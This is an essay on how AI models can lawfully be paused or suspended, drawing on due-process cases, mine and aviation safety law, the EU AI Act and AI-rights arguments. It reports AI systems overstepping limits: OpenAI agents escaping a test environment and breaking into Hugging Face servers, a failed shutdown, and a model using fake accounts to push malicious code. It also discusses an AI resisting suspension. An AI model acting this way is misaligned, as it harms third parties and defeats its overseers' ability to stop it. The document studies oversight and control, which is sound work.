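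OpenAI now has a faster way to carry out a halt. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every research job in which a model produces output. The system can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job, and the output also halts if the system itself goes down. The stop happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. The remaining delay occurs because computers briefly store an earlier permission to run, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

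The 35 seconds begin when a person decides to stop the job or an automatic rule triggers the stop. In September a person knew about the alert within about 18 minutes, so most of the delay came after that. A faster switch helps more if the main fault was in the automatic shutdown than if staff were unsure whether they had the authority to interrupt an expensive run. OpenAI's rule that staff should pause when in doubt addresses that uncertainty only if they trust the rule.

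### Whether the experts are independent

Due process does not require any of these people to be independent, but the tests that courts apply to doctors and panels are still useful for examining them. The financial test is the hardest for them to pass, because those who own shares in the company bear part of the cost of pauses and security measures. By August OpenAI had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It wrote that the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the jobs it covered.

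The same is true of some of the most senior decision-makers. When Anthropic published its 2024 policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. At OpenAI, a committee of the Foundation's board oversees safety, and the Foundation held about 26% of the company after its restructuring in October 2025. A judge with such a stake in one of the parties could not hear the case. The Foundation's board resembles the mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville*, whose village depended on the fines he imposed.

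The two pauses show that a developer will sometimes stop despite the cost. They are weaker evidence of how it decides in doubtful cases, because each followed a failure that was hard to ignore. The August pause came after a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. People outside the company cannot easily count the times staff wanted a pause and did not get one.

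A company can also have a bad reason to pause a model. If the model has done something embarrassing, stopping it quickly may prevent outsiders from reproducing the behaviour and erase the state of the run in which it happened. Managers could describe the pause as ordinary maintenance. An expert who answers to those managers might find it as awkward to insist on keeping the evidence as to insist on a pause.

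OpenAI's main protection against this is disclosure. Any employee may propose that the company disclose an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, 日本時事新聞 reports. The company published an account of the September escape that included the failed shutdown, which it could have left out. After the July incident, it let two outside organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and publish their own reports, but neither could order a halt.

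The decision to restart deserves at least as much attention. OpenAI set the conditions for ending its September pause, carried out the repairs and judged whether they were good enough. In a parole case, *Morrissey* would have required someone not directly involved to make at least one of those judgements. A company could meet that standard by giving the decision to staff who had not built or run the system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). An independent reviewer could question specific claims in such a document, but someone would still have to appoint that reviewer.

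### The dismissal of three safety researchers

*Parham* required a hospital's own doctor to be independent. An employee's independence of that kind depends heavily on whether her employer can dismiss her for an unwelcome decision. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is relevant, although nobody has suggested that it began with an order to pause a model.

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides' accounts. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not specify what each researcher had done.

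Korbak said he was told he had been dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

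The researchers also said that communications about the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council. The first two oversee or review OpenAI's safety decisions.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A developer needs rules about confidential information because a careless disclosure could help someone attack its systems. Dismissing people who broke such rules would not prove that it punishes caution. But an engineer deciding whether to interrupt a costly run has to guess how her managers will react. If she believes the researchers' account, she has a reason to hesitate even if it is wrong. OpenAI's brief explanation did little to correct such a belief.

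Existing law only partly protects an engineer who orders a pause. California's 2025 act forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report certain serious dangers or breaches of the act to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR. The act protects disclosures of information, and an order to stop a model is not one. An engineer dismissed after pausing a model might therefore have to show that the real reason was a report she made along with the order.

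## Experts at the regulator: may officials order a pause without a court?

Unlike a company's own staff, a government official needs statutory authority to order a model stopped and must follow a fair procedure. Neither requirement means a judge must decide first.

### The power has to come from a statute

Officials need legal authority to order a pause, even in an emergency. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held the seizure unlawful because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it.

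A broad safety statute may not be enough either. In 2021 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used its power over workplace dangers to require employers to ensure that about 84 million workers were vaccinated against Covid-19 or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022), reasoning that Congress must clearly authorize an agency to use a power of such economic and political significance. An agency that tried to pause frontier AI under an old statute about consumer products or telecommunications would face the same objection.

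The agency's technical knowledge would not help it much in showing that it has the authority to order a pause. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A judge may respect a regulator's findings about what a model can do, but will decide independently whether the statute allows the regulator to stop it.

The developer must also have a protected interest. It clearly has one in a model it owns and already runs. But suppose a statute required permission before release and gave the regulator wide discretion to refuse. A developer still waiting might have no property interest in the permission, because American law protects a benefit only if the applicant has a legitimate claim to it.

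### When the suspension may come first

Courts have long let officials act before a hearing if the danger is urgent. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), city health inspectors wanted to destroy 47 barrels of poultry they considered rotten. The Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing first, because the owner could sue afterwards and the inspectors' opinion would not bind the court. Suspending an activity before a hearing should be easier to justify than destroying property, because the activity can later resume.

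Four later cases show how soon the hearing must follow. The Court decided the first two only five days after *Parham*.

| Case | What the official suspended | Evidence at the time | Next chance to be heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Barry v. Barchi* (1979) | A racehorse trainer's licence, for 15 days | A test found a stimulant in his horse after a race | No deadline for the hearing; the racing board could take another 30 days to decide |
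| *Mackey v. Montrym* (1979) | A driver's licence, for 90 days | A sworn police report that the driver had refused a breath test | The same day, at the registry of motor vehicles |
| *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) | A bank president's right to work at his bank | A grand jury had indicted him for making false statements to the bank regulator | Within 30 days of his request; a decision within another 60 |
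| *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997) | A university police officer's job and pay | State police had arrested him and filed a drug charge | A meeting after about three weeks |

All four suspensions were lawful when they began. In *Barchi*, the Court held that the test result justified acting at once, although the trainer denied any involvement and two lie-detector tests supported him. But it also held that New York had violated due process, because he could have served the whole 15-day suspension before the board ruled and the state had shown little reason for the delay.

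The driver in *Mackey* lost by five votes to four. The majority thought that a police officer was unlikely to be wrong about whether someone had refused a test in front of him, and that the registry could quickly correct any mistake. It also worried that a hearing before the suspension would encourage drivers to refuse the test and demand a hearing to gain time.

In *Mallen* a unanimous Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days. It considered the harm from the delay, the government's reason for it, and the likelihood that the original decision was wrong. The indictment mattered because a grand jury independent of the regulator had already found probable cause. In *Homar* the Court relied on the arrest and charge for the same reason. However, prosecutors dropped that charge after six days, and the university did not hear the officer's side for another 17. The Court left the lower courts to decide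 whether that was too slow.

In all four cases, the evidence came from someone other than the official who ordered the suspension. For an AI model, such evidence could be a test by an outside evaluator or a log showing that the model had broken out of its test environment. An official's own forecast that a model will become dangerous after more training is weaker evidence. It may turn out to be right, but it is harder to check than a racehorse's drug test.

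The *Mallen* timetable would also be too slow for AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A developer could therefore lose most of its lead during a 90-day wait, even if it won the hearing. Under the Court's reasoning, a developer with that much to lose should get a faster hearing than a suspended bank president.

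### Mines, workplaces and pilots

Under section 107(a) of the US Mine Act, a federal inspector who finds an "imminent danger" must order everyone out of the affected part of the mine, except the few people needed to deal with the problem. A danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm before anyone can fix it. The order lasts until an inspector decides that the danger has gone.

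The mine's operator has 30 days to ask the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, a separate agency, to cancel the order. The Commission must offer a hearing promptly, but neither it nor a court may lift the order while the case is pending.

A workplace safety inspector cannot order a pause without a court. Section 13 of the OSH Act uses much the same definition of danger, but it requires the inspector to warn the workers and the employer and recommend that the Secretary of Labor go to court. A federal judge can then order the employer to remove the danger or keep workers away from it. In an emergency the judge can act without notifying the employer, but only for five days. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, a worker who may be injured can sue to make the Secretary do so. Congress considered letting officials close workplaces themselves but rejected the idea,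 as the Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980).

The Constitution did not require Congress to involve a court. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a similar power to stop surface mining before any hearing. The Court relied on public safety, the statute's fairly specific standards, and the operator's right to an answer within five days to a request for temporary relief. The underground operator has less protection on that last point.

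A regulator for frontier AI would resemble the mine inspectorate more than OSHA. Its staff could know the systems well because they would watch a handful of companies in one industry, whereas OSHA's inspectors visit businesses of almost every kind. The need for speed is a less convincing reason to avoid a court, because a judge can issue a temporary order within hours. The harder problem is that the judge may not be able to understand the evidence that quickly, and may then approve whatever the regulator asks for, as some Wisconsin judges did when they first received requests for forced medication.

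Aviation law treats the urgency of a case separately from its merits. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate immediately if safety requires it. In 1993 it took away the medical certificate of Bob Hoover, a famous air show pilot, after two inspectors reported that his flying had deteriorated. Doctors disagreed about his mental abilities, and he did not get the certificate back until 1995.

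Partly because of his case, Congress created a faster review in 2000. A pilot has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to decide whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the pilot can keep flying during the appeal, which the board must finish within 60 days. A court can review the result.

This arrangement would suit AI better than the Mine Act's. Within a week, a reviewer outside the regulator could decide whether the evidence was urgent enough to justify a pause before a hearing, so a developer facing an order based on weak evidence would lose days instead of months. The fuller argument about what the model can do could take longer, since it might need new experiments.

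### The European Commission's powers

The European Union already has a procedure for restricting a model. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with additional duties if a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The main steps are in Articles 90 to 93:

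1. A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI providers, may send the Commission's AI Office an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The panel has to give reasons.
2. The Commission may require the provider to supply documents and other information.
3. If the information is insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it may test the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
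4. The Commission may request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A request to reduce a risk requires an evaluation that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".

The AI Office may negotiate with the provider before the Commission makes such a request. If the provider offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

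Article 93 uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In an urgent case the Commission may act first and hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards, much as in *Barchi*. The provider can then ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, which stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

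The experts on the panel have less power than the doctor in *Parham*, who could refuse to admit a child. They cannot stop a model, and the Commission does not have to act on their alert. The Commission both investigates and decides, which *Withrow* generally allows American agencies to do. It may also appoint panel members to test a model they have already issued an alert about. That is efficient, but a provider could reasonably object that those experts are checking their own suspicion.

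The larger gap is in training, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The Commission can have a released model withdrawn, but it has a much weaker legal basis for stopping a training run, even though a model that escapes during training may cause harm before anyone sells it.

### What American officials can do now

As of early December 2026, no federal statute gives officials a general power to pause an AI model. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but two months later VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement.

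The government has nevertheless forced one model off the market. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Fable, and within days the Trump administration imposed export controls that made the company withdraw it. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House two days after the release that users might be able to bypass the model's safeguards. Senior officials met the next day and spent 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

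Export controls limit who may receive a technology, so they are an indirect way to stop a model. They usually rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts them from the general federal law on agency hearings and court review, though a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The closest thing to an official pause in the United States therefore came with weaker procedural protection than a mine operator gets.

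Amazon, the source of the warning, was also less independent than a grand jury. It invests in Anthropic and sells AI models of its own, so it could both lose and gain from the withdrawal. A person familiar with the discussions said the administration had asked Amazon for its views. The warning may have been correct, but a neutral factfinder would have wanted someone else to repeat the test.

Another dispute shows why later access to a court matters. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California found in August 2026 that the department could point to no credible threat and was retaliating for the company's public criticism during contract negotiations. The judge did not need engineering expertise to see that the official reason was not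 the real one. The designation was not an order to stop a model, but officials could misuse a power to pause in the same way.

Neither of the two most important state laws lets officials order a pause. California's 2025 act, SB 53, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can ask a court for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

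New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after negotiating amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. The law sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, but that office has no power to stop a model either.

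Congress may go further. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's proposal

In October 2026 a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress became public. Under the bill, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide whether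 to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

The draft therefore followed the OSH Act, under which experts find the danger and a court orders the stop. The experts would be independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, who would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That would avoid the problem in *Tumey v. Ohio*, where the mayor received his fee only if he convicted the defendant, but an evaluator could still hope that a satisfied developer would hire the same firm again.

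*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The draft offered more than current federal law, which provides no power to stop such a model, but it was narrow and would have overridden some state laws. The word "imminent" is the biggest problem, because a model may become dangerous gradually during training, and there may be no point at which an evaluator can say that disaster is close.

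Amodei (2026) made a broader proposal on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei rejects a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable".

The testing principle bears most directly on who may order a stop. As Parekh (2026) summarizes it in *AI*, the government or licensed private testers would examine models and could block both releases and internal training. This is closer to the Mine Act, and it applies to training, which the EU's law largely does not cover. But if private testers could block a model without a government official making the final decision, the plan would face the limits on private delegation in *Carter Coal*.

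Some of Amodei's other ideas would leave less to expert judgement. Under one, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Congress could impose this wait on every company without finding that any particular model was dangerous. Officials would only have to decide whether the new model was significantly more capable, which is a narrower question than whether it is too dangerous to run. Companies would still argue about how to measure capability.

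David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are building. According to Parekh's summary, the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which partly answers this objection. But a company that wanted to catch up would face the rules as soon as it came close. A regulator that hired its experts from the leading companies would also face the problem in *Gibson v. Berryhill*, where optometrists judged their competitors.

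*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather discipline the industry through product liability than through an approval system. Under liability, no one has to find a neutral expert in advance, because a court decides after the harm has happened. Liability also gives careful developers a reason to pause voluntarily. But it works only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay, so it is a poor substitute for a stop order if the feared harm is very large.

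### Asking a judge to halt development

Four nonprofit groups are trying to use a court instead of a regulator. On 12 November 2026 they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and lets courts issue injunctions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five unlawful practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves and developing superintelligence, and quotes the executives' warnings. As of 13 November, no company had responded and no court had ruled.

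A lawsuit gives the developers the full adversary hearing that doctors could omit under *Parham*. But before a judge considers whether the models are dangerous, the plaintiffs must meet several legal requirements, including showing that they lost money or property because of the challenged practices. The California Supreme Court made this easier in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that an organization can meet this requirement if it diverted its own resources to respond to a practice.

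Another obstacle, closer to the subject of *Parham*, is that California courts may decline an Unfair Competition Law case if granting the injunction would make the judge do a regulator's job. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), an appeals court refused for this reason to supervise nursing home staffing levels. A judge who froze frontier AI would have to decide which models the order covered, what the companies could still do and when it was safe to resume. The judge would need continuous expert advice, probably for years.

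The executives' warnings may help the plaintiffs less than they expect. A statement that AI could someday cause a catastrophe is evidence that the risk deserves attention, but it does not show that a particular company is breaking the law or that its next model will be dangerous. A suit over a model that had failed a specific test would be easier to prove, and a judge could grant a narrower order.

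### What *Jarkesy* reserves for courts

The Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) limited federal agencies' power to decide cases themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors. One of the agency's administrative law judges heard the case, and the SEC imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitled Jarkesy to a jury trial in federal court.

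The Court relied mainly on the remedy the SEC sought, a money penalty meant to punish wrongdoing. The Seventh Amendment preserves jury trials in the kinds of cases that English common-law courts used to hear, and those courts imposed such penalties. The SEC's claim also closely resembled common-law fraud. The Court distinguished *Atlas Roofing* (1977), in which it let an agency impose fines under the OSH Act without a jury, because those workplace rules were technical and had no common-law equivalent.

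If an order to pause a model is meant to prevent harm, it is not a penalty and resembles an injunction, which judges have traditionally granted without a jury. *Jarkesy* therefore does not give a developer the right to a jury before a pause or prevent an official from ordering it. If the agency also wanted to fine the developer for lying about a safety test, it would probably have to sue in court. It is less clear whether it would have to sue to impose a fine for breaking a purely technical rule.

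*North American Cold Storage* let health inspectors destroy property first, as long as the owner could go to court afterwards. That is a strong answer to a developer who might still argue that a pause takes away private property and that only a court may do that. *Jarkesy* also does not bind state agencies, because the Seventh Amendment applies only to the federal government.

### Officials whom the President can dismiss

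Congress used to protect some expert regulators by letting the President dismiss them only for a serious reason. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court largely ended this protection for agencies that enforce the law. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another member of the Federal Trade Commission because their service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June the Court held, 6–3, that this limit was unconstitutional, and it overruled a 1935 decision that had upheld it.

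The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must be able to remove the people who exercise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court counted making binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in the government's name as executive power. Ordering a company to stop its model would almost certainly count too. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four to keep the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) criticizes the majority's historical argument about the early national banks, and a new AI regulator would have no similar history to cite.

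So a President could probably dismiss the head of a federal AI regulator for pausing a favoured company's model, or for refusing to pause a critic's. According to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may still protect administrative law judges, ordinary civil servants or officials who work under an agency's head from dismissal. An inspector who orders a pause might therefore keep some protection that the head of the agency has lost.

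The decision also weakens the officials who review stop orders. The statutes that created the mine safety commission and the NTSB limit the President's power to remove members, the same kind of limit the Court struck down in *Slaughter*. The Court did not rule on either body, but both protections are now doubtful. If courts strike them down, the President could dismiss the people who review a stop order as well as the people who issue it.

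This does not make every such official too dependent to satisfy due process. The Supreme Court has accepted hospital doctors and prison staff as decision-makers even though their superiors could make their working lives difficult. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), on which *Slaughter* heavily relies, the Court suggested that a President may not properly control how an official decides a particular case after a hearing, but could dismiss the official afterwards for deciding it badly. An official who knows this may decide as the President wishes without being told to.

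The strongest argument for involving a federal court in AI pauses is now that federal judges have life tenure. A judge may understand less than the regulator about how a model works, but is better placed to ask whether the regulator acted on the evidence or under pressure from the White House. This suggests letting the regulator's experts pause a model briefly and requiring a judge's approval to extend the pause, much as some states let a doctor detain a patient for a few days.

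Congress could also require several officials to agree before the agency acts, or require a vote from a member of the opposing party. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules could make an agency slower or unable to act, which would be a serious problem in an emergency. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the additional votes only to extend a pause. States have more freedom, because *Slaughter* concerns the President's powers and does not prevent California or New York from giving its own AI regulator a fixed term and protection from dismissal.

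## If the AI itself had rights: three suspensions worked through

Suppose the law gave some future AI a liberty interest. No AI has one today, and scholars disagree about whether any ever should.

### The arguments for and against rights

Salib and Goldstein argue for AI rights to protect humans, so their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious. They expect companies to build AI systems that can carry out long-term plans as well as people can, but with goals that people do not share. The law treats such a system as property that its owner may retrain or delete at will, so humans and AI systems each have a reason to disable the other first. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. They conclude that existing law makes the danger worse. They would let AI systems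 own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, because a long series of profitable trades would give both sides something to lose from fighting.

Corporations have legal rights, but a government can still dissolve them, so Alexander and Simon see no special obstacle to switching off an AI that has only a corporation's status. An AI with natural personhood is a difficult case because they would give it a right to "continuity of existence", which would protect its state and identity and forbid its permanent deletion. A reversible suspension would restrict only the AI's liberty, and governments already restrict people's liberty through quarantine and civil commitment.

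The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman oppose AI rights, worrying that they would stop people from turning off a dangerous system. Alexander and Simon have a good answer to the legal part of this worry, since a right to liberty has never ruled out all confinement. Their answer to the practical part is less certain. They accept that suspending an AI takes less paperwork if it has no rights, but expect an AI with rights to resist less.

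That expectation draws on the off-switch game, a mathematical model that Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors published in 2017. In the model, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. It has a reason to wait if it is unsure what the human wants and expects the human to choose sensibly. Alexander and Simon apply the idea to an AI that has something to lose from being off. They argue that if the law guaranteed that a suspension would be reversible and limited in time, the AI would probably lose less by accepting it than by resisting. But the AI would have to believe the guarantee, and it would need goals that could be delayed. An AI that wanted something it could get only this week would lose a lot from even a short suspension.

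Their criteria for personhood require an AI to have a strong inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises, as well as reasoning, autonomy, a persistent identity and perhaps sentience. A system that nobody could align would probably not qualify. A government could then argue that an AI it wants to suspend is misaligned, so it is not a person and has no right to a hearing on whether it is misaligned. Commitment law avoids this circular reasoning because people with severe mental illnesses keep the right to contest the diagnosis. A statute on AI rights would have to settle an AI's status beforehand and leave it in place until the hearing ended.

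### Which human case fits

A developer could claim to resemble a parent, since it made the AI, shaped its behavior, and may look after it in some ways. Alexander and Simon note, for example, that Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly for the models' welfare.

*Parham* trusted parents because the law presumes that natural affection guides them. That presumption fits a developer poorly, because a developer sells the AI's work. It may lose revenue by suspending a popular model and save computing costs by suspending an unpopular one, so its financial interests could distort the decision either way. Creating the AI does not give the developer a parent's authority either, and even parents needed a doctor's agreement in *Parham*.

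When the state was J.R.'s guardian, the U.S. Supreme Court based its presumption of good faith on a statutory duty rather than on affection. A legislature could impose a similar duty on developers, which would give courts some basis for presuming their good faith, though Justice Brennan's objection to that presumption would still apply. The developer would also have a greater conflict of interest than Georgia had, because a single company would act as guardian, applicant and hospital.

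The prison cases fit less well because Larry Jones had already lost most of his liberty through a conviction. An AI that had done nothing wrong would start with more liberty than Jones, which suggests that it should get at least the hearing he got. But Jones faced compulsory treatment, and suspension alone involves no treatment. Retraining is closer to Walter Harper's medication and might be more intrusive than the drugs, since it could change the values the AI would use to judge the treatment. For an AI that has already caused serious harm, Alexander and Simon propose a trial.

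Unlike a hospital doctor admitting a stranger, a developer's engineers already know the AI and depend on it for their work. Commitment is also supposed to help the patient, so a person wrongly admitted may at least receive some care. Suspension gives the AI nothing and serves only to protect others.

In that respect, suspension is most like quarantine. In *Barmore v. Robertson* (1922), the Illinois Supreme Court upheld the quarantine of a boarding-house keeper who carried typhoid but was not ill. But in *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that Sweden had violated the rights of a man with HIV by isolating him without first considering whether less severe measures would work. A government applying that rule would have to consider cutting off an AI's internet access, removing some of its tools, or having people approve its actions before suspending it.

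Quarantine is a good model for the first few days of a suspension. For a longer one, the commitment of a free adult is a better model, because predicting what an AI will do is more like predicting violence than testing for typhoid. The government would then have to prove its case by clear and convincing evidence, as in *Addington*.

It would also have to restart an AI that was no longer dangerous. Florida kept Kenneth Donaldson in a state hospital for almost 15 years. In *O'Connor v. Donaldson* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state may not simply confine a person who is not dangerous and can live safely in freedom. Unlike a discharged patient, who can walk out of the hospital, an AI needs a computer that somebody pays for. An AI that won its case might therefore stay off because nobody would run it, much as J.R. stayed in hospital because the state had not found him a home.

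### The interview, the adviser and the review

*Parham* required the doctor to interview the child. An evaluator can question an AI too, but the AI's answers may be poor evidence of what it will do. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

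AISI's researchers later recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often carried out attacks even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It also frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

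Interviewing the AI would still be worthwhile, because it might point out that an apparent attack was part of its assigned task, and because it would have a chance to be heard before losing its liberty. But the decision-maker should give more weight to the AI's actions than to its statements.

Evaluators have an advantage over psychiatrists because they can repeat a test many times. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains that developers normally freeze a language model's weights before evaluating and releasing it, so it learns nothing permanent from its conversations. An expert can therefore test the same weights that would run again after the suspension. Such testing would work less well if the system kept learning, or if the danger came from something in the saved state that the test left out.

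Alexander and Simon suggest that the adviser be an agent whom the AI chooses in advance, because the AI will be unconscious during the review. The government would keep a register of these agents, who could be people or specialized AI systems, and the review board would appoint one for any AI that had not chosen. An agent whom the AI chooses is more independent than Harper's advisers, most of whom worked for the institution that was medicating him.

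The agent would also need to see the evidence, which a developer may want to keep secret. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. That concern is reasonable for a published report, but at a hearing the agent and the decision-maker would both have to see the full evidence, under a duty of secrecy if necessary.

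At a periodic review, a psychiatrist asks whether the patient has improved. A suspended AI does not change, so its reviewer would instead ask whether new evidence had appeared, or whether better containment or a way to correct the fault had become available. Alexander and Simon think the government should have to justify each extension, perhaps by showing that no recent method would make the AI safe without damaging its autonomy. The government would also have to start each review, as in *Doe v. Gallinot*, because a suspended AI cannot ask for one.

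### Whether danger is a technical question

Experts can investigate what an AI can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards around it work. But engineers who agree on every measurement could still reasonably disagree about whether the remaining risk justifies a suspension. A legislature could set the acceptable level of risk in advance and leave experts to decide whether a particular AI exceeds it.

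Capability alone should not be enough to justify a long suspension. In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the Supreme Court let a state confine a sexual offender after his prison sentence, but noted that a finding of danger is not ordinarily enough for indefinite commitment. Kansas also had to prove a mental abnormality that made his behaviour hard to control. If capability were enough, a government could suspend any AI that was good at computer security, including one that had only used that skill to repair software.

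Even the measurements are uncertain. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the rate of improvement changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

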